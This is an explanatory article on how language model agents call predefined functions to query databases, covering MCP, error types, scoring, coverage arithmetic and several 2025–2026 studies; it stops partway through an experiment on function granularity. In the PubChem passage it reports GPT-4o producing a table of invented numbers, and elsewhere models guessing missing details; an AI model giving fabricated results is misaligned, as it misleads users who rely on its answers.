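# Language model agents that call predefined functions: how function design and the model's choices affect reliability

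## How a language model calls a predefined function

Function calling lets a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates more text, use other software. An LLM cannot search a database, check today's prices or send an email by itself, but it can write a short structured request for a function, which is a piece of code with a fixed job. The request names the function and gives the values the function needs. A program around the model then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Developers also call this tool calling or tool use, and most of the literature uses "tool" and "function" interchangeably.

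Many systems that answer questions from databases and APIs (the interfaces through which programs request data from one another) use a restricted form of function calling. Programmers write and check a set of functions in advance, and the model decides whether to call any, which to call, in what order, and with what values. The main alternative is text-to-SQL, in which the model writes the database query itself. With predefined functions, programmers write the query, so the answer depends on how well they designed the functions and how well the model chooses among them.

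The harness is the ordinary software that sends text to the model, runs the calls the model requests and returns the results. An agent is a model that works in a loop with a harness, requesting calls, reading results and deciding what to do next.

### An invented example: eight river stations

Suppose a fictional river authority keeps a database of water samples from eight monitoring stations, coded RV-01 to RV-08. A user asks, "Which station had the highest mean nitrate in 2025?"

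The authority's programmers have written two functions. One, `get_station_mean`, returns the average concentration of a substance at one station over one year. The other, `get_station_peak`, returns the highest single reading. Each contains a fixed database query. For each function the model receives a definition like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "get_station_mean",
  "description": "Returns the mean concentration of one substance at one station over one calendar year, in mg/l. To compare stations, call it once for each station.",
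  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "station_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Station code, RV-01 to RV-08"},
      "substance": {"type": "string", "enum": ["nitrate", "nitrite", "phosphate"]},
      "year": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["station_id", "substance", "year"]
  }
}
```

The schema, the machine-readable part, specifies the function's name, its arguments (the values it needs) and their types. Here, the station code is text, the substance must be one of three words, the year is a whole number, and every argument is required. The description explains to the model, in ordinary prose, what the function does and when to use it.

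For the first station, the model should produce this call:

```json
{
  "name": "get_station_mean",
  "arguments": {"station_id": "RV-01", "substance": "nitrate", "year": 2025}
}
```

The model should then make seven more calls, identical except for the station code. Suppose RV-08 is highest at 6.8 milligrams per litre and RV-03 is second at 6.1, but RV-03 was higher than RV-08 in 2024.

### One call, step by step

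The harness first sends the model one request containing the user's question and the definitions of both functions. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They therefore take up room in the text that the model can process at once, and the developer pays for them as input. In Anthropic's guide for the Claude models, *How tool use works*, the developer specifies the operations and the form of their inputs, and the model determines when and how to call them. The model sees the schema and, later, the result, but not the code behind the functions.

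The model then replies with either text or one or more function calls. By default, the model chooses between them. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a function when the request matches the function's description and the answer is not already in the conversation. Developers can override this choice. For example, OpenAI's settings let them forbid calls, require at least one, or force a call to a particular function.

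A call is only text, and nothing happens in the database until the harness reads the function's name and arguments, checks them against the schema and runs the code. Both companies also offer a strict mode, which guarantees that the arguments fit the schema. This prevents a missing year or a substance that is not on the list, but the model can still write 2024 instead of 2025, since both are whole numbers.

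The harness then adds the call and its result to the conversation, with an identifier that links them, and sends everything back to the model. The model may request another call or answer the user. The loop ends when the model replies without a call or when the harness reaches a limit the developer set. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) stopped each run at 40 turns or 60 calls in an experiment on welding data, described in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents for manufacturing decision*. They use the term orchestration for the model's part of the loop, in which it chooses the functions, the items to apply them to and the order, decides when to stop, and combines the results, while ordinary software handles the rest.

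On the river question, the model could call the function for one station at a time or make all eight calls in one reply, which the harness would run together. The choice affects cost because the model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation at every turn. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and companies charge by the token. If the question and the definitions take up *b* tokens and each call with its result adds *r*, eight calls in separate turns need nine requests, which carry *b*, *b* + *r* and so on up to *b* + 8*r* tokens, or 9*b* + 36*r* in total. Eight calls in a single turn need two requests, which carry 2*b* + 8*r* tokens in total. In a newer variant, OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a small program that makes the calls.

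OpenAI can store the history on its own servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input. The input can be much larger than the output. In one part of the welding experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, averaged 75,608 input tokens and 1,583 output tokens per task.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

A developer can write function definitions into the harness, but increasingly they come from elsewhere through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which programs offer functions to language model agents. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to link AI applications to outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), and Anthropic's directory listed more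 than 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers functions, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that communicates with it. *Tools* (2026), the chapter of the MCP specification on functions, sets the rules for this exchange. The client requests a list of functions, and the server returns each one's name, description and input schema, with an optional output schema. To run a function, the client sends its name and arguments, and the server returns the result in a set format with a flag that marks a failed call. The protocol has had no sessions since the version of 28 July 2026, so each request must be understandable on its own. To keep track of something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, a server returns an identifier that the model must supply in later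 calls.

The developer decides how to design the functions. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, point out that the same capability can appear as many small functions, as a few that each cover a type of task, as a pair that separates reading from writing, or as one function for everything. The river authority could publish `get_station_mean` on its server, or a function that ranks all the stations by a chosen substance and year. Both would conform to the protocol, but answering the user's question would take eight calls with the first and one with the second. The protocol also leaves open how much control the user has over calls. Its maintainers recommend that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but do not prescribe how to arrange this.

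### Where an answer can go wrong

In Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, the company's engineers mention wrong functions, wrong arguments, too few calls and misread results. An agent can also make no call when it needs one, or draw the wrong conclusion from results that it has read correctly. On the river question, the six failures look like this:

- The model makes no call. It names a station from general knowledge about rivers and farming, or simply guesses.
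- The model calls the wrong function. The word "highest" in the question leads it to `get_station_peak`, and it compares single readings instead of yearly means.
- The model supplies a wrong argument, such as nitrite for nitrate or 2024 for 2025.
- The model leaves out a call. It stops after RV-07 and never learns the value for RV-08.
- The model misreads a result. It attaches the value for RV-08 to RV-07, or takes an empty result for a zero.
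- The model combines the results wrongly. All eight means are in the conversation, each with its proper station, and it still names RV-01.

Sometimes a model is right not to call a function. If the user had left out the year, the best reply would have been to ask for it. Models do not always ask for missing information. Anthropic warns that Claude, asked only "What's the weather?", may guess New York as the location, and that its less capable models are more likely to do this.

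Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, sort failed calls into selection errors (a wrong, invented or omitted function) and argument errors (malformed, missing, wrong or fabricated values). They also separate calls that fail to run from calls that run but are wrong, which are more dangerous for users. For example, if the model enters "last" as the year, the harness rejects the call and the model can try again, but if it enters 2024 by mistake, the function returns a valid number for the wrong year. When one call's result feeds the next, such an error can also make every later step wrong. Checking the calls cannot catch errors the model makes afterward, when it misreads the results or combines them wrongly.

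Ajenifujah and colleagues looked for errors of this kind. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI access to software that classifies the condition of a welding tool from sensor signals, and asked questions about eight welds, such as which one showed the most wear. In an audit of 72 attempts, 15 ended in a wrong answer, although every valid call had returned the correct value. In ten cases the model had not retrieved a value that decided the answer. In four it had the decisive value and still chose wrongly, and in one it invented arguments for a function that takes none. Thirteen of the 15 failures came from GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, both already dated when the experiment ran in July 2026, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current models fail. Still, the failures show that a model can answer wrongly even when its functions work correctly and a few lines of ordinary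 code could settle the question.

### Selection, arguments and completion

Researchers score agents at three points, and an agent that scores well at one can fail at another. Paschalides and colleagues use definitions precise enough to apply to the river example. For each task, they write a reference list of the calls that solve it and compare the agent's calls with that list.

Selection accuracy measures whether the agent picked the right functions. In its simplest form, as in *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of the field, it is the share of steps at which the agent chose the correct one. Paschalides and colleagues use a score known as F1, which ignores the order of the calls. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference list, recall is the share of the reference list that the agent covered, and

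F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Both needless and missing calls therefore lower F1. An agent that made the eight correct calls and then eight needless ones to `get_station_peak` would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

Argument accuracy is the share of required argument values that the agent supplied correctly. The river question requires 24 values, three for each of eight calls, and a missing call counts as three wrong values. Task completion is 1 if the task ends in the right result and 0 otherwise. Its average over many tasks is the share that succeeded.

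| What the agent does | Selection (F1) | Argument accuracy | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes eight correct calls, answers RV-08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Makes eight calls with the year 2024, answers RV-03 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Stops after RV-07, answers RV-03 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Makes eight correct calls, answers RV-01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent chose the right function every time, but the answer is still wrong. Testing only the calls would miss the error in the last row, where both measures of calling are perfect but the user gets the wrong station.

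Scores from different studies should be compared with care, since studies can calculate scores with the same name differently. *AI Agent Systems* counts a call's arguments as correct only if all of them are, so the run with the wrong year would score 0 on arguments, compared with 0.67 under the other definition. Paschalides and colleagues also match calls to the reference list in order. Taken literally, that rule would mark all eight station codes wrong for an agent that worked from RV-08 down to RV-01, even though its answer would be right.

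Measuring task completion also misses some errors. If RV-03 had been the highest in 2025, the agent that stopped after RV-07 would have given the correct answer without checking RV-08. Ajenifujah and colleagues graded only the final answer and then replayed the runs that failed, so they would not have noticed that such an answer was lucky.

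## Predefined functions compared with queries the model writes

Programmers can test the query inside a predefined function before any user sees a result. In the river example, `get_station_mean` might contain this one:

```sql
SELECT AVG(value_mg_l)
FROM samples
WHERE station_id = :station_id
  AND substance = :substance
  AND year = :year
  AND status = 'accepted'
```

The three names that begin with a colon are placeholders, and the harness fills them with the arguments from the model's call. The rest of the query is fixed, so the model cannot misspell a column, read from the wrong table or forget the last line, which excludes samples the laboratory rejected.

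In text-to-SQL, the model works from the question and a description of the tables, and the names in that description may not show that rejected samples stay in the database. Suppose RV-03 has twelve accepted nitrate readings with a mean of 6.1, and one rejected reading of 60 from a contaminated bottle. Without its last line, the query still runs normally, but it includes the rejected reading and returns a mean of 10.2 for RV-03. That number is plausible, but it puts RV-03 ahead of RV-08, at 6.8, so the user gets the wrong station.

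Fixed queries also limit which questions the model can answer. If a user asks which stations exceeded 10 mg/l in at least three separate months, neither of the authority's two functions can return the answer, although the database contains the necessary data. A model that writes its own SQL can try to answer the question.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Library coverage is the share of users' questions that the existing functions can answer. Call it *c*. Let *a* be the accuracy on those covered questions and *b* the accuracy of whatever handles the rest. Then

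share correct = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*b*

Suppose the functions cover 70% of questions and the model answers 98% of those correctly. The covered questions contribute 0.7 × 98 = 68.6 points. If the system refuses everything else, *b* is 0. If it lets the model write SQL for the remaining questions, and that SQL is right 85% of the time, those questions contribute another 0.3 × 85 = 25.5 points.

| Arrangement | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
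|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, refuse the rest | 68.6% | 1.4% | 30.0% |
| Functions, model-written SQL for the rest | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Model-written SQL for everything, 85% accurate | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0% |

Adding the fallback raises the share of correct answers by 25.5 points, but it also makes wrong answers about four times as common. Whether it is worth adding depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, then letting the model write SQL for an uncovered question scores *b* − (1 − *b*)·*k* on average, where *b* is the probability that its answer is correct. This is better than refusing as long as *k* is below *b*/(1 − *b*), which is about 5.7 when *b* is 0.85. A river authority collecting facts for a newsletter would probably accept the fallback, but one deciding whether to close a drinking-water intake probably would not.

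The gain in correct answers from adding a function also depends on the fallback. If the authority extends coverage from 70% to 80%, the share of correct answers rises by 9.8 points in the system that refuses questions its functions don't cover, and by 1.3 points in the system that falls back to SQL.

The formula assumes that the system can tell which questions its functions cover, which is a separate skill. If the model answered a tenth of the uncovered questions by calling a function that did not fit, the refusing system's wrong answers would rise from 1.4% to 4.4%.

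### How accurate model-written SQL is in 2026

The value of *b* varies widely with the database. Spider, an older academic benchmark, uses small databases with about 28 columns on average, and models passed 85% on it some time ago. Spider 2.0 uses company-style databases with hundreds or thousands of columns. According to *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026), OpenAI's o1-preview scored 91.2% on Spider but 21.3% on Spider 2.0 when the newer benchmark appeared.

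That result is now far out of date. By the end of May 2026, the best system on XLANG Lab's leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, scored 90.31, and the next three between 82.81 and 86.28.

These scores are hard to interpret because many of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples they audited and in 52.8% of those from BIRD Mini-Dev, another common test. Only 121 of the Spider examples had public reference queries. When Jin and colleagues corrected the BIRD examples, changes in agents' scores ranged from a 7% fall to a 31% rise, and some agents moved up to nine places in the ranking. XLANG Lab keeps checking its scoring, so it may have removed some of the Spider errors since.

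*EntSQL* (2026), one of two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 with lower scores, uses questions that depend on long business documents. With only the question and the table definitions, no system got more than 0.8% of the hardest queries right. With the full documents, the best average over 1,066 English questions was 15.9%. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right rule in a long text, since systems did better when they received only the relevant passage.

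*ESQ-Bench* (2026) has 550 questions on Oracle databases, divided into three tiers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 79.8% of the questions in the first tier, 60.3% in the second and 57.2% in the third. It had scored 95.8% on the third tier of an earlier set, which had 48 questions in that tier. The drop of almost 40 points is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures based on a few dozen questions.

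The analyst firm AIMultiple reports 86.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, and 67.7% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. This comparison is also weak. The firm scored each model only on questions where the model had picked the right database, so the two scores cover different questions.

A small amount of documentation can matter more than the choice of model. Rumiantsau and Fokeev asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same 100 questions about a retail database, with one attempt each. The models scored between 45.5% and 50.5% when given only the table definitions, and between 67.7% and 68.7% when also given a 4-kilobyte document explaining how the company calculates its measures and how to interpret ambiguous words. The differences between models were not statistically significant in either condition. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells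 software for managing definitions of measures like these.

The 85% assumed above is therefore realistic for a strong model on a database that someone has prepared and documented. For a database with cryptic names and unwritten rules, 50% or less is a safer guess, which makes the case for predefined functions stronger.

### The Ontario Power Generation study

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, has the second sort of database. Its nuclear plant records have grown through decades of piecemeal changes, and most of the people who consult them cannot check an SQL query. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of two systems built by researchers at the company and Dalhousie University, one around predefined functions and the other around SQL written by the model. Both used GPT-4o,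 so a difference in results should come from the design.

In the system with functions, a question goes first to a main agent, which answers directly or passes the question to a sub-agent. Each sub-agent covers one subject, such as work orders, and only sub-agents can call functions. The sub-agent picks a function and supplies the arguments. Ordinary software then checks the type of every argument, and the system makes the model try again if one is invalid, such as a date in the wrong format. Because the model supplies only arguments and the software validates them, a user also cannot get a harmful database command to run by putting it in a question. The system logs every step so that staff can trace failures.

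Retries also help when the main agent picks the wrong sub-agent. If a user asks "how many work orders are filed against SG2", the equipment code may lead the main agent to the equipment sub-agent, which finds nothing. The main agent can then try the work order sub-agent. The system limits the number of retries, but when no function fits the question, it still wastes time and money on some pointless attempts before refusing.

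The study compared predefined functions with a system that combined stored queries and newly written ones. It extracted the user's intent and searched a store of example queries. If an example matched closely, the system reused it with the new values; otherwise the model wrote a new query with the examples as a guide. Another agent then checked the table and field names against the database schema and corrected mismatches before the query ran.

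De Costa and colleagues first had a language model grade the answers, and the two systems came out almost level:

| Measure, graded by a model | Functions | Model-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 4.55 | 4.50 |
| Relevance to the question and the retrieved data | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| Faithfulness to the retrieved data | 4.40 | 4.36 |

The company's subject experts then scored the answers against correct ones that people had prepared, from 0 for a completely wrong answer to 5 for one that another expert might have given. The system with functions scored notably higher. It was consistently right or partly right, while the SQL system often produced entirely wrong answers. The researchers report no test of statistical significance, so the direction of the gap is better established than its size.

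The automatic grades did not show the gap because the grader penalised only invented content, so a system that retrieved nothing and accurately said so still scored well. The faithfulness measure also cannot detect when a query returns the wrong rows, because it compares the answer only with the rows returned. In the river example, the answer "RV-03, with 10.2 mg/l" would be faithful to the query that did not exclude the rejected sample.

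De Costa and colleagues also describe when the model should answer without retrieving anything. It needs no query to answer "What day is it today?" or "What functions do you support?", or to put data already on the screen into a table. Needless retrieval adds delay and cost, and the extra text can distract the model and lead it to make things up. GPT-4o handled this decision without much help, but the team's tests suggested that smaller models, with fewer than 70 billion parameters, generally struggled to combine conversation with function calling.

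The system could not yet handle questions in which one result supplies the argument for the next call. For example, a user might ask how many bearings are in stock for a piece of equipment. The stock function needs a part number, but the user has given an equipment number, so the system would first have to call the function that lists the equipment's parts and find the bearing there. The company had functions for both steps, so its coverage of single steps was higher than its coverage of the questions people wanted to ask. The team planned to add a reasoning model to draw up a plan before the other agents started work.

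Functions also did not solve the problem of jargon. Staff write "WR" for work request and "megger the motor" for an insulation test, and some abbreviations have several meanings. A model that misreads a term will pick the wrong function or argument, even if the SQL inside the function is good.

The main drawback of the approach is the work of writing and maintaining the library. To reduce this work, the team used text-to-SQL to draft the functions, and experts checked the drafts. The model still writes SQL, but an expert reads each query once before anyone relies on it.

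### FinAI Data Assistant and the limits of its test

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured cost and delay as well as accuracy in *FinAI Data Assistant*, a study of financial questions. Their system has a small set of SQL templates, some for market data such as share prices and others for fundamentals (items in companies' accounts). The model chooses a template for each question and fills in the company, item and period. They compared this with a text-to-SQL system on requests like "What are the latest 10 daily closing prices for NVIDIA?", and counted an answer as a success only if it contained all the requested values.

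Text-to-SQL cost substantially more per question than the template system, and its cost varied more. It was also slower with every model. The template system completed every test case, while text-to-SQL failed some with each model.

Much of this is due to the test questions. Each of the roughly 110 questions asks for one company's share price, accounts or an item from those accounts over one period, such as Coca-Cola's revenue for one quarter or Tesla's share price for the past 30 days. None asks for a comparison between companies, a ranking or a reason. The researchers wrote the templates for these questions, so coverage is necessarily 100%, and the share of correct answers in the formula reduces to *a*.

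The study shows that a model can reliably choose among a few templates and fill them in, and that writing a new query when a template exists costs more and adds errors. Filling in a template is not trivial, since the model has to supply the company's ticker symbol (its code on the stock exchange), such as KO for Coca-Cola. In a separate test, the models were near-perfect at this for companies in the NASDAQ-100 index, and good but less reliable for the larger S&P 500. The study cannot show how the two systems would compare on the questions analysts ask in practice, because it left out the questions on which the template system would fail. For example, finding which of ten companies had grown fastest would take either ten calls and a calculation, or a new template.

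A more informative test would collect questions from users before anyone wrote the functions, and report results separately for questions the functions cover and those they don't.

### How much of the demand a library can cover

Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025) used such a set of questions in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*. Executives at a very large bank had sent data requests to the bank's database administrators, who checked the SQL for each one. The researchers grouped queries that were identical except for constants, such as a date or a client number. Each group corresponds to one query with placeholders, like the one inside `get_station_mean`.

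About 30% of the bank's queries had a form that occurred only once, and another 22% had a form that occurred twice. If the questions had arrived one after another, a library that kept every query approved by an administrator would have reached a coverage of slightly over 0.5 without anyone trying to anticipate questions. A programmer who generalised from past requests could presumably do better, but many one-off questions would remain uncovered.

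Jivani and colleagues built a system, TeCoD, to exploit this repetition. A small trained model checks whether a new question matches a stored template. If it does, the language model fills in the constants while software forces it to reproduce the rest of the query exactly. On recurring questions from the BIRD benchmark, accuracy was almost 90%, up from about 60% when the model was only given similar examples.

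The remaining errors could also occur with predefined functions. Some came from choosing the wrong template, but most came from entering wrong values in the right one. In one case, the question mentioned account number 3 and a total amount of 3539, and the model entered 3539 for both, a mistake that a fixed query structure doesn't prevent.

Accuracy on questions with no matching template fell by 3 to 7 percentage points because the matcher sometimes forced them into a template that did not fit. It correctly rejected about 89% of them. If half the questions are covered, and accuracy is roughly 90% on those and 45% on the rest, the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 68%, compared with 55% for the version that only saw examples. Most of the models were small (1 to 15 billion parameters), and stronger ones would gain less.

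Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) give a more optimistic picture in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* They collected 20,489 queries over 376 databases and removed the table names, column names and values, leaving only the structure of each query. The 140 most common structures covered half of the queries, the top 605 covered 70%, and the top 2,565 covered 90%.

These figures cannot serve as estimates for a real library. Most of the queries come from benchmarks written to test systems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated others. More importantly, a query structure without table and column names is much more general than a function. The most common structure in the collection is "select something from a table where something equals a value", but a river authority would need to decide which tables and columns this applies to before offering it as a safe function. The shape of the curve is more useful than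 the numbers because it shows that early functions cover many questions each and later ones cover few.

### Shared definitions

Developers can cover more questions without writing a function for each one by predefining only the parts that models tend to get wrong. A semantic layer is a set of agreed definitions for the quantities an organisation reports, such as "revenue means online sales, excluding cancelled orders", and the ways users may break them down. It can be a document that the model reads and may misapply, like the one Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave their models. In the other form, the model chooses a quantity and a breakdown, and ordinary software turns the choice into SQL.

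Ganz and Perigaud (2026), who work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, tested this second arrangement in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. They ran 11 questions about a fictional insurance company 20 times each. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, the semantic layer could not express the joins (links between tables) that three of the questions needed, so it covered 8 of the 11 (72.7%).

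| Questions | Semantic layer, both models | Text-to-SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text-to-SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 covered | 100% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| 3 not covered | 0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| All 11 | 72.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The semantic layer answered every question it covered correctly and returned an error message for the rest. Text-to-SQL attempted every question, and its wrong answers looked plausible. The overall scores hide this difference. By the formula, sending only the three uncovered questions to text-to-SQL would give 91.8% with Sonnet and 100% with Codex. Three questions are far too few to estimate *b*, but they show that the questions outside a library's coverage are not necessarily the hardest for the model, since these three were awkward for dbt's software but easy for Codex.

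Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to cover the missing questions with as few new data tables as possible, and it added three. The semantic layer could now answer all 11 questions, and scored 98.2% with Sonnet and 100% with Codex. Text-to-SQL also improved, to 90.0% with Sonnet and 84.1% with Codex, because the new tables already joined some of the data. Much of the benefit of preparing data therefore applies to both approaches. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026), from the US laboratory PNNL, relies on this in a tool for studying how heatwaves and cold spells affect the power grid, where errors also have serious consequences. The tool still has a model write SQL, which experts can audit, but reorganises the data into tables that suit the questions.

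A model using a semantic layer can still choose badly and give a wrong answer. In a smaller trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% on the eight covered questions. A high score also does not require a hand-written layer. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 when Bodo, another software company, ran the same 11 questions through a system that prepares its own description of the database. Because several products can answer every question correctly, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

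### One general query function

Another compromise is to give the model a single function that can express many queries. *Querying Databases with Function Calling* (Shorten, Pierse and colleagues, 2025) describes one called `query_database`, designed by a team mostly from the database company Weaviate. Its only required argument is the collection to search, which the model must pick from a list. Optional arguments add a text search, filters, a calculation such as a count or an average, and a grouping. The model supplies typed arguments and never writes SQL, so it can't make a syntax error or name a collection that does not exist.

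Suppose a user wants the average price of a restaurant's seasonal specialties that cost less than $20, with separate averages for vegetarian and other dishes. With the general function, the model has to choose the menu collection, search for seasonal specialties, filter on price, average the price and group by the vegetarian field, and it can get any of these choices wrong. A narrow function written for this question would take at most one argument.

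The researchers generated 315 such questions over five invented organisations, each with three collections, and tested eight models. They counted a call as correct only if it matched the reference call exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 74.3%, and GPT-4o scored 71.8%. Both chose the right collection about 97% of the time, so most errors were in the details of the query. Filters on yes-or-no fields were the easiest, at 87.5% for both models. Filters on text were the hardest because models confused them with text searches. For example, a request for menu items described as "spicy" could plausibly mean either. In another case, GPT-4o used the operator TYPE instead of COUNT to count exhibits by museum.

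Every question required data, but all the models sometimes answered without calling the function. GPT-4o mini did this in 0.95% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53.97%, which accounts for most of Gemini's poor score. Splitting the general function into one per collection made almost no difference for GPT-4o (72.3% against 71.8%).

The models date from 2024, and current ones would surely score higher. Exact matching also marks some correct calls as wrong, because two different calls can return the same data. The pattern is still informative. The general function covers far more questions than a handful of narrow ones could, but it leaves the model to make many choices that a vetted query would have fixed in advance. It also cannot join collections, and joins are a common source of trouble in real databases.

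### When the model writes the whole request or analysis

PubChem, the chemical database of the US National Library of Medicine, accepts requests as web addresses that follow strict rules, rather than as SQL. In *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks*, Sze and Hassoun (2025) gave GPT-4o eight typical tasks, such as finding compounds with a shape similar to the blood-pressure drug losartan. Using its built-in web search, GPT-4o completed none of them, though three answers were partly right. In one task, it first told the user to visit PubChem and, after a more detailed prompt, produced a table of invented numbers.

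Asking GPT-4o to write the request URLs worked better. It attempted five of the eight tasks and succeeded in three, two of which needed several steps. In the other two, the URL was faulty. In the remaining three tasks, either PubChem had no suitable interface for programs or GPT-4o produced no URL. The researchers found that, for a highly specific operation, the model needed the complete URL template in its prompt. A complete template with blanks to fill is close to a predefined function, except that the model can still alter the fixed part.

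The researchers could fully reproduce the results of PubChem's website through its programmatic interface in only two of the eight tasks. Functions that wrap such an interface will lack whatever it leaves out, even if they are well tested.

In clinical research, the model may have to write an entire statistical analysis. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data from a study of 7,802 eyes with a retinal disease. The original researchers had published their code, so the agent's analysis could be compared with theirs. The agent did three kinds of task in three modes with different degrees of independence, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs.

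In one task, the agent had to plan and carry out an analysis. The original study had included 5,978 eyes in its first comparison. In all six runs in two of the modes, the agent included only 5,794, because it wrote a strict inequality that excluded the boundary value, which the original analysis had included. The code ran without an error message, and repeating the analysis to check for mistakes would have produced the same wrong number.

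The plans were often better than the code. One of the best plans explicitly excluded the number of injections from the statistical model, but the agent's own code included it. In another task, the researchers supplied a detailed plan that also excluded it and explained why. Seven of the eight runs that finished then had the right number of eyes, but the injections still went into the model, an error that a reader who checked only the plan would have missed. In four of the eight, the estimate of how strongly a patient's initial sight predicted recovery was between 1.22 and 1.26, against 1.43 in the original.

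A predefined function can take such choices away from the model. In *Leveraging Large Language Models and Agent-Based Systems for Scientific Data Analysis*, Peasley, Kuplicki and colleagues (2025) gave an agent only three functions for analyzing a mental health dataset. One finds the variable that matches a concept, another returns a variable's definition, and the last runs a regression, a standard method for measuring how two variables are related. The model chooses the two variables, but it cannot change which factors the regression adjusts for, including age, sex and income, because the programmers wrote them into the code.

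When the researchers repeated a question, the agent's answers agreed in 94.8% of cases, even though the underlying model, Mixtral 8x7B, was small. The eye study shows that agreement is weak evidence of correctness. The researchers had GPT-4 grade the answers, and it rated 80.3% of them accurate, but the nuclear plant study gives reason to treat a model's grades with caution. The agent became unreliable when a question involved five or six variables, and it cannot answer a question that calls for different adjustments.

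The reliability of a predefined function depends on how well people check its code. When Wu and colleagues tested the published analysis of the eye data, they found that several variables violated an assumption of the statistical method, and that the code ignored the possibility that measurements were grouped by patient. Experts had written that code, and a medical journal had published the results. A predefined function based on it would have included the correct eyes every time, but it would also have repeated these faults in every user's answer until someone found them. The programmers could then have corrected them in one place.

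## How much one function should do

A function's granularity is how much work it does. `get_station_mean` covers a single station, while a function at the other extreme would handle every request the authority accepts. Granularity affects how many functions the model must choose from, how many arguments it must fill in and how many calls a task takes.

### The river functions at four levels

Suppose the river authority's system supports eight operations. Four read data: the mean of a substance at a station over a year, its peak, the latest reading, and the list of open alerts. The other four make changes by creating or deleting an alert, or by scheduling or cancelling a sampling visit. Paschalides and colleagues defined four levels of granularity for their experiment, MCP-GRANITE, and the authority could publish its operations at any of them.

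| Design | Functions | A call for the mean nitrate at RV-01 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose | 8, one for each operation | `get_station_mean(station_id="RV-01", substance="nitrate", year=2025)` |
| Task-level | 4: `analyse_readings`, `get_status`, `manage_alerts`, `manage_visits` | `analyse_readings(statistic="mean", station_id="RV-01", substance="nitrate", year=2025)` |
| Read and write | 2: `river_query`, `river_control` | `river_query(action="station_mean", station_id="RV-01", substance="nitrate", year=2025)` |
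| One function | 1: `river` | `river(action="station_mean", station_id="RV-01", substance="nitrate", year=2025)` |

In every design, the model has to pick one of eight operations, which amounts to three yes-or-no decisions (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). With single-purpose functions, it makes all three by choosing a function name. With task-level functions, it makes two by choosing among four names and the third by filling in an argument, such as "mean" or "peak". With the read and write pair, it makes one by choosing the name and two by filling in arguments. With `river`, it makes all three by filling in arguments. Broader functions make choosing a function easier but filling in the arguments harder.

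Broad functions also weaken the schema. The schema of `get_station_mean` requires a year, so strict mode prevents a call without one. `river` must also accept a threshold for alerts and a date for visits, neither of which is needed to request a mean. The programmers would normally make every argument except `action` optional, so the schema would allow a request for a mean with no year.

The designs in the table only regroup the operations, so comparing eight stations still takes eight calls with any of them. Programmers can also fuse steps, so that one call does the work of several. If `analyse_readings` returned the mean for every station, the agent would need only one call. Programmers often regroup and fuse at the same time, which makes experiments on granularity hard to interpret.

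### The MCP-GRANITE experiment

Paschalides and colleagues were interested in agents that run on local hardware, such as in a factory or a home, where developers often can't switch to a larger model. They wrote 81 scenarios in nine domains, including smart homes, healthcare, warehouses and farming. Each domain has three easy scenarios that take one or two calls, three medium ones that take four or five, and three hard ones that take nine or ten. They programmed each domain's operations once and put four interfaces on top. The user's request, the underlying code and the data were the same for all four.

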